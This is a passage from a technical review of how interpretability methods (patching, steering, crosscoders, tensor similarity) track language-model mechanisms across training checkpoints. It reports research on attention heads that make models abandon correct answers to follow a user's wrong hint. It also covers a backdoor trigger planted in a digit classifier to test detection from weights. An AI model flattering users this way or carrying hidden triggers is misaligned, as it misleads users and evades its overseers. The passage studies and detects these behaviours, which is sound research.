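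Passing these controls doesn't rule out side effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four language models by adding directions for behaviours such as refusal and flattery. As one control, Raj added random directions, scaled to change the models' predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real ones did. The real directions moved the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random ones had almost no effect. But the real directions also lowered accuracy on a separate test of arithmetic word problems by an average of 10 percentage points, even at settings chosen to limit losses on three protected tests to 3 points. Most of the individual drops were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the average is a reason to test abilities that the direction wasn't supposed to affect.

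Jiang concludes that removing a single direction can't establish whether a network needs a variable, even if the effect is large. In the (y, y) example, a network that reads only the first coordinate fails when that coordinate is removed, although the second still contains y. Ablation is still useful for comparing two checkpoints. If removing u specifically lowers refusals, the later checkpoint depends on something along the mapped direction, whether or not it also has an unused copy of the variable.

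### Similar directions with different effects

Three studies from 2026 help explain why researchers should measure a direction's effect rather than infer it from geometry, a probe or a successful ablation. None of them removes a mapped direction from a later checkpoint.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used linear maps fitted on neutral text to carry directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. For steering, they used the difference between class averages, and a carried difference kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own difference. Steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

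Part of that gap comes from the way AUC works. Near its maximum of 1, a probe can lose a third of the separation between two classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUC. On a scale that measures separation directly, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it, which exceeded the steering share in 9 of 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the study set in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, and this poorer fit may account for part of the loss. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same three models. The study supports the claim that probing tends to transfer better than steering, but it provides much weaker evidence of how much better.

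It also found that directions with dissimilar geometry can have similar effects. In two cases, a sentiment direction mapped into Gemma had a cosine of −0.17 or −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, yet steered about 70% as strongly. Most of Gemma's own direction lay along dimensions unrelated to sentiment, and the mapped directions had little component along those dimensions. A low cosine between the mapped and re-estimated directions therefore doesn't prove that the mapped one will have little effect.

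Raj tested whether the cosine between two directions predicts how steering along one affects the behaviour associated with the other. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in the other behaviour, so it gave some indication of whether that behaviour would increase or decrease. But the size of the cosine, ignoring its sign, had a correlation of 0.04 with the size of the change, which was indistinguishable from zero. Layer depth mattered more, with an average change of about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the models and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths tested.

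In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found attention heads that passed an ablation test but failed when their activations were patched into a different prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to questions about adding and subtracting times by 1.875. The largest drop on other types of question was 0.486. The selected heads' activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it.

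Quirke then moved that head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matching time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head had therefore carried over general information about the source prompt, not a specific instruction to add.

The full test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and question type, and none of the heads tested transferred a computation cleanly. The test's limited sensitivity may partly explain this. A task direction known to work raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

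None of the three studies compares checkpoints from one training run, so a researcher can't use their numbers to judge how much effect a mapped direction should keep. Sadeghi and Becker's models differ in design, width and training, which could make their directions harder to map than those of two checkpoints from the same run. Raj compared directions for different behaviours within the same model, so the correlations are weak evidence about directions for the same behaviour at different checkpoints, which may be much closer together. Quirke moved activations between prompts without changing the model, so training can't have caused the failures there. The studies show ways the inference can fail, but not how often it fails between checkpoints.

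## What have causal tests found across the training of language models?

Language models with public checkpoints let researchers run causal tests on real training histories. Most of the main studies so far either intervene within one checkpoint at a time or assume that both checkpoints use the same coordinates. Some transfer things that have no coordinates to align, such as attention patterns or written reasoning. None of these studies has patched activations through a fitted alignment map.

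### The same steps with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked how Pythia models solve the indirect object task over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. In the example sentence, John's name appears twice and the right answer is Mary. By the end of training, the models find it in three steps:

1. Induction heads, joined in the larger models by duplicate-token heads, detect the repeated name.
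2. S-inhibition heads pass this on and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name movers copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The heads that do these jobs change during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which found the next item in a sequence (such as Friday after Thursday), lost this function late in training, just as a different head gained it. The model's performance stayed stable during these changes.

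The researchers used path patching to test whether the three steps survived these changes. This method alters one group of heads but lets the change reach the output only through a chosen group of later heads. They then divided the effect by the effect of altering everything that could act along the same route. Suppose altering all the earlier heads that feed the name movers narrows the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" by 2, and altering only the S-inhibition heads narrows it by 1.2. The S-inhibition heads then account for 60% of the effect.

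These percentages were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They changed little after the circuit formed, even when individual heads replaced one another. The study checked every later checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model and about a third of those available for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, in the sense that the same kinds of heads passed information to the same other kinds. But the researchers identified the heads separately at each checkpoint and never moved an activation between checkpoints. The S-inhibition heads could therefore send their signal along one direction at 10 billion tokens and along another at 300 billion without changing the percentages. Components outside the description could also change, and they account for up to half of the effect at some steps.

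The study tested the algorithm only on this task. For choosing pronouns, it measured which components belonged to the circuit and found that many could change even late in training. This leaves open whether the algorithm changed too. The study also warns that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions than the simple tasks it used.

### Features followed across checkpoints

Crosscoders can follow a feature even if its direction changes. They extend sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints together. If x₁ and x₂ are two checkpoints' activations for the same input, it computes

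f = ReLU(x₁E₁ + x₂E₂ + c)

and reconstructs the activations as fD₁ and fD₂ (leaving out any offsets). Each entry of f is the strength of one feature on that input. The strength is the same for both checkpoints, but the feature has its own direction in each, given by a row of D₁ and a row of D₂. No separate alignment map is necessary, because the crosscoder learns the correspondence while it learns the features.

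*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, then checked how well the models predicted text when reconstructions replaced their real activations. Prediction loss mostly rose by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. If the study measured loss in the usual natural-log units, a rise of 0.2 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 18%, and a rise of 0.35 by 30%. The crosscoders' features therefore miss some of what later layers use, especially when the checkpoints are far apart.

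The study also estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the feature influences the output, and compared it across checkpoints. Two features from Pythia-1B show how this effect can change. The percentages are each checkpoint's share of the feature's total estimated effect.

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
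| A singular noun for a woman | 55% | 10% | 34% |

The first feature's effect at the last checkpoint is less than a third of its effect at the first. The second feature loses most of its effect early and later regains some of it. Good reconstruction at all three checkpoints would not have revealed either change.

The shares don't measure a feature's absolute effect, since a feature that barely affects any checkpoint could still have equal shares. They also don't identify which later components use the feature. Because each feature has a single strength for all checkpoints, if harm and a phrase typical of harmful requests always occurred together in the crosscoder's training text, the crosscoder could combine harm at one checkpoint and the phrase at another into one feature.

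### Procrustes across model sizes

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and used a language model to label its features with concepts such as "Newton's laws". They then applied the same autoencoder to earlier checkpoints without aligning their representations, although they used Procrustes elsewhere in the paper. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 training steps, compared with over 99% at the end.

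The share of active concepts rose overall, but it fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 before rising by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features or that training may have temporarily become less effective. Fitting a rotation from step 30,000 to the final checkpoint could help distinguish these explanations. If the missing concepts reappear after the rotation, the model probably kept them in different coordinates.

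The researchers fitted Procrustes maps from the finished smaller Pythia models to the finished 12-billion-parameter model. They cite high CKA scores as evidence that the maps preserved the original geometry. If they compared each smaller model's activations before and after mapping, as their description suggests, even a random rotation would have scored 1, because CKA ignores rotation. A high score would therefore not show that the smaller model matched the larger one. In the analyses of training, layers and model size, the researchers recorded which features were active without changing any activations, so these analyses provide no evidence about causal roles.

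### Tracking the contents of boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to patch between a language model and its fine-tuned versions, and it found that a pretrained mechanism had largely survived. Its prompts to Llama-7B listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The key is in Box D, the map is in Box K", and ended with a phrase such as "Box D contains the", for which the right answer is "key".

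"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do an entity-tracking task as well as the whole model, even when every other head's output was replaced with its average. It then tested the same heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B.

| Model | Training data for fine-tuning | Whole model's accuracy | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
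|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The original heads therefore still account for most of the performance, but for less than half of the improvement. Goat scored 16 percentage points higher than Llama, while the score of the 72 heads alone rose by only 7. A direct search for circuits in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72.

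Patching within each model suggested that the heads also kept their functions. Some heads identify the list position of the object the prompt asks about, others pass this position on, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object. In one test, the source prompt asked about the third box and the base prompt about the first. Patching the position heads made the model name the third object in the base prompt, so these heads carried the position rather than the name of the box or the object.

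Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching. They ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt, then replaced the output of selected heads in Llama with the raw output of the same heads in the fine-tuned model, without applying a map. Llama's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model when they replaced the output of the heads that fetch the object. It also rose substantially when they replaced the output of the heads that pass on the position.

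The position result is stronger evidence that the mechanism persisted. The heads that fetch the object act directly on the output, so replacing their output gives Llama something close to the fine-tuned model's finished answer. But after the position patch, Llama's own later heads still have to use the position to find the object. Because no map was fitted between the two models, a large rotation of the relevant coordinates would have made the signal unreadable to those heads. Their success therefore also suggests that fine-tuning left these coordinates largely unchanged.

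The study covers only one task. Its patches between models went only from the fine-tuned models into Llama, so it doesn't show whether the later layers of Goat or FLoat could use Llama's original position signal, though the patches within those models make this plausible.

### Directions for truth

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that patching gave different results in the two directions. The main experiments compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with later versions that had gone through either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, or the developer's full post-training. The models had to judge whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were true.

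The researchers first patched hidden states within each model, moving them from a true statement into a false one and scoring how much the patch at each layer and token changed the answer. For the Llama models, these scores correlated at 0.979 or above between base and later versions on all seven datasets. But the scoring set every location in the lower half of the range to zero, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. At some individual locations, the scores still differed by as much as half the full scale.

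Du and colleagues then patched between models, assuming that the models shared coordinates. Patches from base to post-trained models almost always worked, but patches in the opposite direction often failed. They conclude that post-trained models can still use the old representations of facts but have also developed new ones.

A change of scale might explain this difference. As in the earlier refusal example, a patch can fail because its value is too small for the receiving model, while a larger value patched the other way still works. A rotation of the coordinates would not easily explain the difference, because it should disrupt patches in both directions. A linear map fitted on neutral text could test the scale explanation.

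The truthfulness direction, a difference between class averages, transferred more consistently. It was very similar across models in raw coordinates, so the researchers added the base model's direction to a post-trained model's activations to change its answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", or subtracted it to do the reverse. They measured the effect as a fraction of the largest possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For example, if this difference rose from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect would be 1.44 out of a possible 1.8, or 0.80.

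On six datasets, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 on the fully post-trained Llama. Using the post-trained model's own direction instead changed the result by at most 0.04. For each test dataset, the researchers estimated both directions from the other five, so the agreement did not depend on reusing the same statements. For refusal, they found that the base model's direction differed from those of post-trained models and was generally much less effective at steering them.

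These experiments show that a direction taken from a model before post-training can still control its answers afterward. It is less clear what the direction represents. The prompts included four examples with the answers "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the researchers took the activations from the last token, just before the model answered, so the direction could partly represent the word the model was about to say. Prompts that ask for "FALSE" when a statement is true would help separate that word from the statement's truth. Adding a direction also doesn't show that the model normally needs it. Testing that would require removing the direction (an ablation).

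### Heads that follow a wrong hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied a behaviour that people often attribute to post-training. In this behaviour, a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option when the prompt contains a hint, such as "I think the answer is B." They tested four kinds of hint across several model families and looked for the attention heads responsible.

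In three of five models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. To test whether post-training had built this ability into the heads, the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a post-trained model. Query weights help determine which tokens a head attends to, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. The post-trained model still followed hints about as often as before.

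The copied weights also had to work with activations from layers that post-training had changed. If the coordinates had shifted a lot, the heads would probably have stopped working and the model would have followed fewer hints. The result suggests that the coordinates remained compatible, but the change in behaviour could come from other weights that determine what reaches the heads. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified.

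Post-training did affect when models used these heads. Most base models followed hints in plain text but could rarely answer questions in chat format, so chat training appeared to have created the behaviour. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, the Llama-3.1-8B base model followed hints in chat format about as often as a model that had undergone full supervised fine-tuning. Resetting eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different descendant of the base model, reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%.

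The most direct comparison of checkpoints covered Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B before and after their final reinforcement-learning stage. This stage followed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Hints generally raised the probability of the wrong option more after reinforcement learning than before it.

The researchers ran the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on the same prompt and exchanged their attention patterns in six middle layers. An attention pattern lists how much each head draws from each token. It doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, so the exchange needs no alignment map, although the heads must correspond between checkpoints. For hints that suggested an answer, the exchange moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's response. For example, if a hint raised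 the probability of the wrong option by 0.20 in the earlier checkpoint and by 0.30 in the later one, moving 65% of the way would bring the earlier checkpoint's increase to 0.265.

The first controls were less convincing, because some random sets of six layers in Tulu also moved the response by 63% to 74%. The researchers noticed only afterwards that these sets included the layer with the main head that carries the hint's effect to the answer. They then specified in advance new controls that excluded this layer and others already linked to the behaviour. None of the 20 new random sets in either model moved the response by as much as 30%.

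Together, the experiments suggest that the mechanism existed before post-training and became easier to activate or more influential afterwards. The exchange also shows how a mechanism can persist while its effect on behaviour changes, since the middle layers direct attention differently but appear to work through heads that already existed. The evidence mostly concerns multiple-choice questions, and the same heads had only a modest role in free-form answers.

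### Carries in addition

A causal test can fail even when the information is readable in the same checkpoint. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared versions of Olmo-3-7B on addition problems. Its tests of internal activations used the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and the final model, so the differences could reflect both DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed it.

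Probes detected carries about equally well in both checkpoints. At the last token of the prompt, they identified whether a column received a carry with 71% accuracy in the earlier checkpoint and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common answer would score 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, accuracy was 57% and 61%, so the probes found only a weak signal there.

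To test whether the models used the signal, Dalton chose problems where changing a carry should change exactly one digit. For example,

1347 + 2125 = 3472.

The tens column adds 4, 2 and a carry of 1 to get 7. Removing the carry should change only that digit, making the answer 3462. Each intervention used a pair of problems, one with the relevant carry and one without it.

| Intervention | Earlier checkpoint | Final model |
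|---|---|---|
| Swap a learned subspace | 1.6% of 64 pairs | 12.5% of 64 pairs |
| Patch eight tokens' activations directly | 0% of 64 pairs | 0% of 64 pairs |

The percentages are interchange intervention accuracy, which counts a swap as successful only if the model gives the complete predicted answer. The learned subspaces occupied about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so changing too little of the activation doesn't explain the poor results. In the earlier checkpoint, the swaps also altered other digits in more than a third of cases. Moving activations along the probe's direction did no better than moving them along unrelated directions.

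The final model's eight successes against one are weak evidence that its carry signal gained a causal role, because the method searched for the best layer, location and subspace separately in each checkpoint, and even the better result failed for seven out of eight pairs. The model might spread the carry over more tokens or layers than the patches covered, represent it nonlinearly, or solve the problems without using a carry as a separate variable.

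Dalton also patched between the two checkpoints in raw coordinates, with same-input patches to control for disruption. On 15 pairs of naturally generated solutions, patching in states with the opposite carry raised the odds of the predicted digit relative to the original digit by roughly 23% to 46%. The effect was similar within and between checkpoints, which hints that their coordinates are compatible. But the sample is small, the effect on the complete answer was weaker, and direct patching had already failed on the 64 controlled pairs. The study hasn't established the carry's causal role in either checkpoint, so it can't settle whether that role persisted.

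One checkpoint can use another's written reasoning without an alignment map because both take the same text as input. In a further test on 100 problems, Dalton gave each checkpoint either its own reasoning or the other's and had it finish the answer.

| Checkpoint that finishes the answer | Given earlier checkpoint's reasoning | Given final model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 89% correct | 96% correct |
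| Final model | 91% correct | 95% correct |

The source of the reasoning mattered more than the checkpoint that used it. However, both checkpoints got 98% or 99% right without supplied reasoning, so the test mainly measured how often the supplied text led them to a wrong answer. Ten of the earlier checkpoint's explanations ended in a wrong answer on problems that both models could solve directly. When given these explanations, the earlier checkpoint repeated all ten wrong answers and the final model repeated seven. Post-training appears to have improved the reasoning the model writes, but there is no clear evidence that it changed how the model responds to reasoning it is given.

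### A direction that turns

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) separates three questions that a study of directions can easily confuse: whether information remains readable, whether its direction stays the same, and whether the same causal computation uses it. It tests only the first two, by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt.

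The data contained 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. For each checkpoint, Nabi calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, then compared the directions of these differences across checkpoints in raw coordinates. Their cosine averaged 0.453 over 28 layers (an angle of about 63°). Directions from separately trained probes had an average cosine of 0.445. Probes still distinguished the groups with an AUC of 1.00 after reinforcement learning.

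The perfect AUC may reflect the probes' reliance on vocabulary rather than anything specific to reasoning, since a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 0.991. The cosine is hard to interpret without knowing how much it varies within one checkpoint. With 1,024 dimensions and only 400 examples, many different probe directions could separate the groups almost perfectly. Estimating the directions separately from two halves of the data at the same checkpoint would show how much of the difference comes from sampling.

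Nabi didn't fit an alignment map, so the low cosine could reflect a rotation of the coordinates, a change in what separates the two groups, or both. If a rotation fitted on unrelated text aligned the directions, a rotation of the coordinates would be the more likely explanation. Nabi doesn't claim that the mechanism stayed the same or that it changed.

### How the cases compare

The findings fall into groups that a similarity score alone would not distinguish.

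| Finding | Study | How it matched the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry and causal role both kept | Du and colleagues, for the truthfulness direction | Assumed shared coordinates |
| Compatible activations and causal role kept | Prakash and colleagues | Assumed shared coordinates |
| Heads kept, their influence on answers changed | Gupta and colleagues | Exchanged attention patterns and assumed shared coordinates for weights |
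| Components changed, algorithm kept | *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* | Identified the components afresh at each checkpoint |
| Feature matched, causal role changed | *Crosscoding Through Time* | Learned matching features |
| Information kept, causal role unconfirmed | Dalton | Compared separate probes and assumed shared coordinates for patches |
| Features active, causal role untested | Sawmya and colleagues | Applied the final checkpoint's features to earlier ones |
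| Information kept, direction changed, causal role untested | Nabi | Assumed shared coordinates |

The clearest cases of persistence come from comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Their raw coordinates often remain compatible, so patching activations from one model into the other can succeed without a map between their representations. When a raw patch fails, the mechanism may have changed or the coordinates may have moved. Studies that assume shared coordinates can therefore confirm persistence more easily than disappearance, which may make persistence look more common than it is.

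## Are there measures that compare the computation itself?

A failed patch between checkpoints would be easier to interpret alongside a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Researchers have tried comparing the functions that two sets of weights define, the sets of networks that could carry out the same algorithm, and the rules by which two networks' internal states change over time.

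### Comparing functions through the weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose tensor similarity, a score calculated from the weights alone. It requires a multilinear network, which uses only additions and multiplications, so that each output is a polynomial in the inputs. The basic unit is a bilinear layer. It multiplies the input x by two weight matrices, L and R, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙), and combines the products using a third matrix, D:

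output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)).

A layer with two inputs, one hidden unit, D = 1, L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1) outputs x₁x₂. Exchanging L and R gives x₂x₁, which is the same function. We can write each layer as a table whose entry in row j and column k is the coefficient of xⱼxₖ. The two tables are [0 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 0], and their cosine similarity is 0 even though the layers always give the same output.

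The solution is to split each table into a symmetric part, which is the average of the table and its transpose, and an antisymmetric remainder:

[0 1; 0 0] = [0 ½; ½ 0] + [0 ½; −½ 0].

The remainder adds ½x₁x₂ − ½x₂x₁ to the output, which is 0 for every input. The second layer has the same symmetric part and the opposite remainder, so the cosine between the symmetric parts is 1. The same idea works for polynomials of higher degree, whose coefficients form a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions.

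Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then weight the coefficients so that the score measures how well the outputs agree, on average, over random inputs from a normal distribution. Nobody has to draw the inputs, because the average has an exact formula. For two single-output layers with symmetric tables A and B, the average product of their outputs is

2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B).

Dividing by the typical sizes of the two outputs gives a score between −1 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

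Linear networks are the simplest case. The copying and swapping networks described earlier compute different functions, and their tensor similarity is 0, even though their hidden layers are identical and their CKA is 1. The copying network and the version altered by Q compute the same function, and their tensor similarity is 1, although their CKA is 0.71.

### What the score found during training

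Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on addition modulo 113 and compared pairs of checkpoints. The network soon fitted its training examples, and its accuracy on new sums later jumped from chance to perfect. The similarity scores fell into three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, the memorised solution and the final one. The function kept changing after accuracy jumped, and the frequencies in the network's embeddings settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its minimum.

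Accuracy alone would not have revealed this late reorganisation, but some of it may not affect addition at all. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 marking the number's value. About half of the coefficients for each output multiply entries for two different values of the same number. At least one of those entries is 0 in any sum, so changing these coefficients doesn't affect any answer. It still lowers tensor similarity, which uses random inputs where both entries can be nonzero. The changing frequencies suggest that these coefficients don't account for all of the reorganisation.

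The researchers found a similar problem in a separate test. They trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on those inputs. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight distributions but was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, so some weights had almost no effect on the answer.

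In another experiment, a one-layer network learned to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. Training began with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit at a time up to 9. The researchers then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed 9 from the training data, and put it back. The part of the tensor that controls the output for 9 was nearly the same in all stages that included 9. When they removed 9, this part returned to something like its earlier state, while the parts for other digits changed little. CKA between the networks' final outputs and the cosine between their raw weights showed these changes much less clearly.

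A behavioural test would also have found that the network had forgotten 9. A backdoor, which makes a network misbehave only when the input contains a hidden trigger, is harder to find. The researchers added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on new images without the diamond remained at 81%.

They summarised each measure by a contrast, which is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average for checkpoints on opposite sides.

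| Measure | Before-after contrast |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output 9 | 0.43 |
| Behaviour on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The behavioural test worked best, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. Tensor similarity detected a change without using any images and traced it to the right output. It didn't show that the change was a backdoor, since learning to recognise 9 better would also alter that output. Tensor similarity also needs a checkpoint from before the attack to compare against.

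The largest test used 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct periods, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. This result is harder to interpret than the backdoor result because there was no known change to check the periods against.

### The same function by different steps

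Tensor similarity compares functions, so for a single layer it can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output. In deeper networks, it can give such algorithms different scores, but for an unhelpful reason. Suppose the first layer of each of two networks computes x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. One network's second layer multiplies the first two values and the other's squares the third, so both networks output x₁²x₂².

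A full comparison of these functions would give a score of 1. But the full tensor of a deep network is too large to build, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues remove the antisymmetric parts one layer at a time. Their algorithm for stacked bilinear layers gives these two networks a score of 0. A low score between deep networks could therefore mean that the function has changed or that the layers divide the computation differently. If the score is 1, the functions still must match up to a positive factor.

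That guarantee could make some patching unnecessary. A researcher could split two checkpoints at the same layer and treat the rest of each network as a function of the hidden state at that layer. If the coordinates differ between checkpoints, the researcher would apply the alignment map first. If the two functions score 1, every possible patch at that layer has the same effect on both outputs, up to a constant factor, which no finite set of patches could establish. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues haven't tried this, but they suggest comparing separate paths through a network as a next step.

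A score slightly below 1 would be much weaker evidence than a score of 1. If the later layers have 100 equally large, independent outputs and only the refusal output reverses its sign, the score is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. The score for the refusal output alone is −1, so researchers would have to check the relevant output separately.

The main practical obstacle is that most current language models aren't multilinear. Their attention and activation functions use operations that a polynomial can't represent exactly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones, but a developer would have to choose this design before training.

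### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare algorithms more directly. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, meaning a description of the algorithm in terms of variables and causal relationships, without anyone having to write that description down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

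Nobody can list every network that uses a given algorithm, so Sun and Toneva create a sample. They identify components that don't affect a network's behaviour, then change those components to produce variants that should still use the same algorithm. To compare two networks, they predict each one's activations from the other's, using linear maps that can't enlarge any vector. The larger of the two prediction errors is the distance between the networks.

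Let p₁ be the share of trials in which the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, and let p₂ be the corresponding share for the second network. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each share is about ½ and congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0.

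Adding p₁ and p₂ can hide a difference between the two sets of variants. Suppose the first network's variants form a tight cluster in the middle of the second network's widely scattered variants. The first network is always closer to its own variant, but the second may always be closer to the cluster than to another scattered variant. Then p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and congruity is 1, although the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal the difference.

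In the first experiment, Sun and Toneva used algorithms they had designed by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates without sorting. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, with different sizes and weights. Congruity was high between transformers that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding ones. This is good evidence that the score can distinguish between algorithms that perform the same task.

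The paper then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task, changing attention heads that earlier studies had found to be outside the relevant circuit. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, models in a family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ. The comparison would be more convincing if it included two models from one family that solve the task differently.

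A third experiment compared GPT-2's next-word predictions with its method of identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets or quotation marks, whose prediction the researchers had expected to depend more on grammar. None of the three experiments compared checkpoints from one training run.

### What the bounds require

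Sun and Toneva also try to prove that the similarity of two networks' representations limits how different their interpretations can be. They define the distance between interpretations by taking each network that implements one and finding the nearest network that implements the other, then using the largest of these gaps in either direction. Their bounds use the following quantities:

- d is the distance between the two networks' representations.
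- κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the first interpretation and of the second.
- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error when a linear map predicts each network's output from any of its layers, or the layer from the output.
- Δ limits the difference between the two networks' outputs.
- ω limits how much the representations miss of what the researcher measures in the circuits.
- ℓ limits how far a representation can move when the circuit changes by one unit.

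The interpretations are then at most

κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

apart, and at least

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (ℓ + 1)

apart.

The upper bound is useful only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small, which requires all implementations of an interpretation to be alike. They are not alike among the general linear solutions Braun and colleagues described, but similarity is more plausible among their minimum-norm solutions, provided the distance ignores rotations. Geometry is therefore informative when something else, such as noise in training, has already ruled out most other ways to implement the algorithm.

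A more serious problem is that the lower bound can't show that two interpretations differ. One of the paper's lemmas proves that, under the same assumptions, d can't exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator of the lower bound is therefore never positive, so the bound guarantees only that a distance is at least zero or some negative number, which is true of any distance.

The lemma also limits what measuring d can add to the upper bound. In the same example, the terms other than κ₁, κ₂ and ω add up to between 0.25 and 0.5, whatever the measured value of d. This happens because, when δ is small, every layer must be almost a linear copy of the output, so two networks with similar outputs must also have similar layers. But questions about mechanisms often concern variables that the output doesn't reveal, such as whether a model refused a request because it was harmful or because it contained a certain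 phrase.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the level of description has to be fixed in advance. If any mapping between a network and an interpretation is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always count as equivalent, provided each has at least one unused variable. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can make any algorithm pass a patching test. In the congruity test, the researcher sets the level by choosing which components to change.

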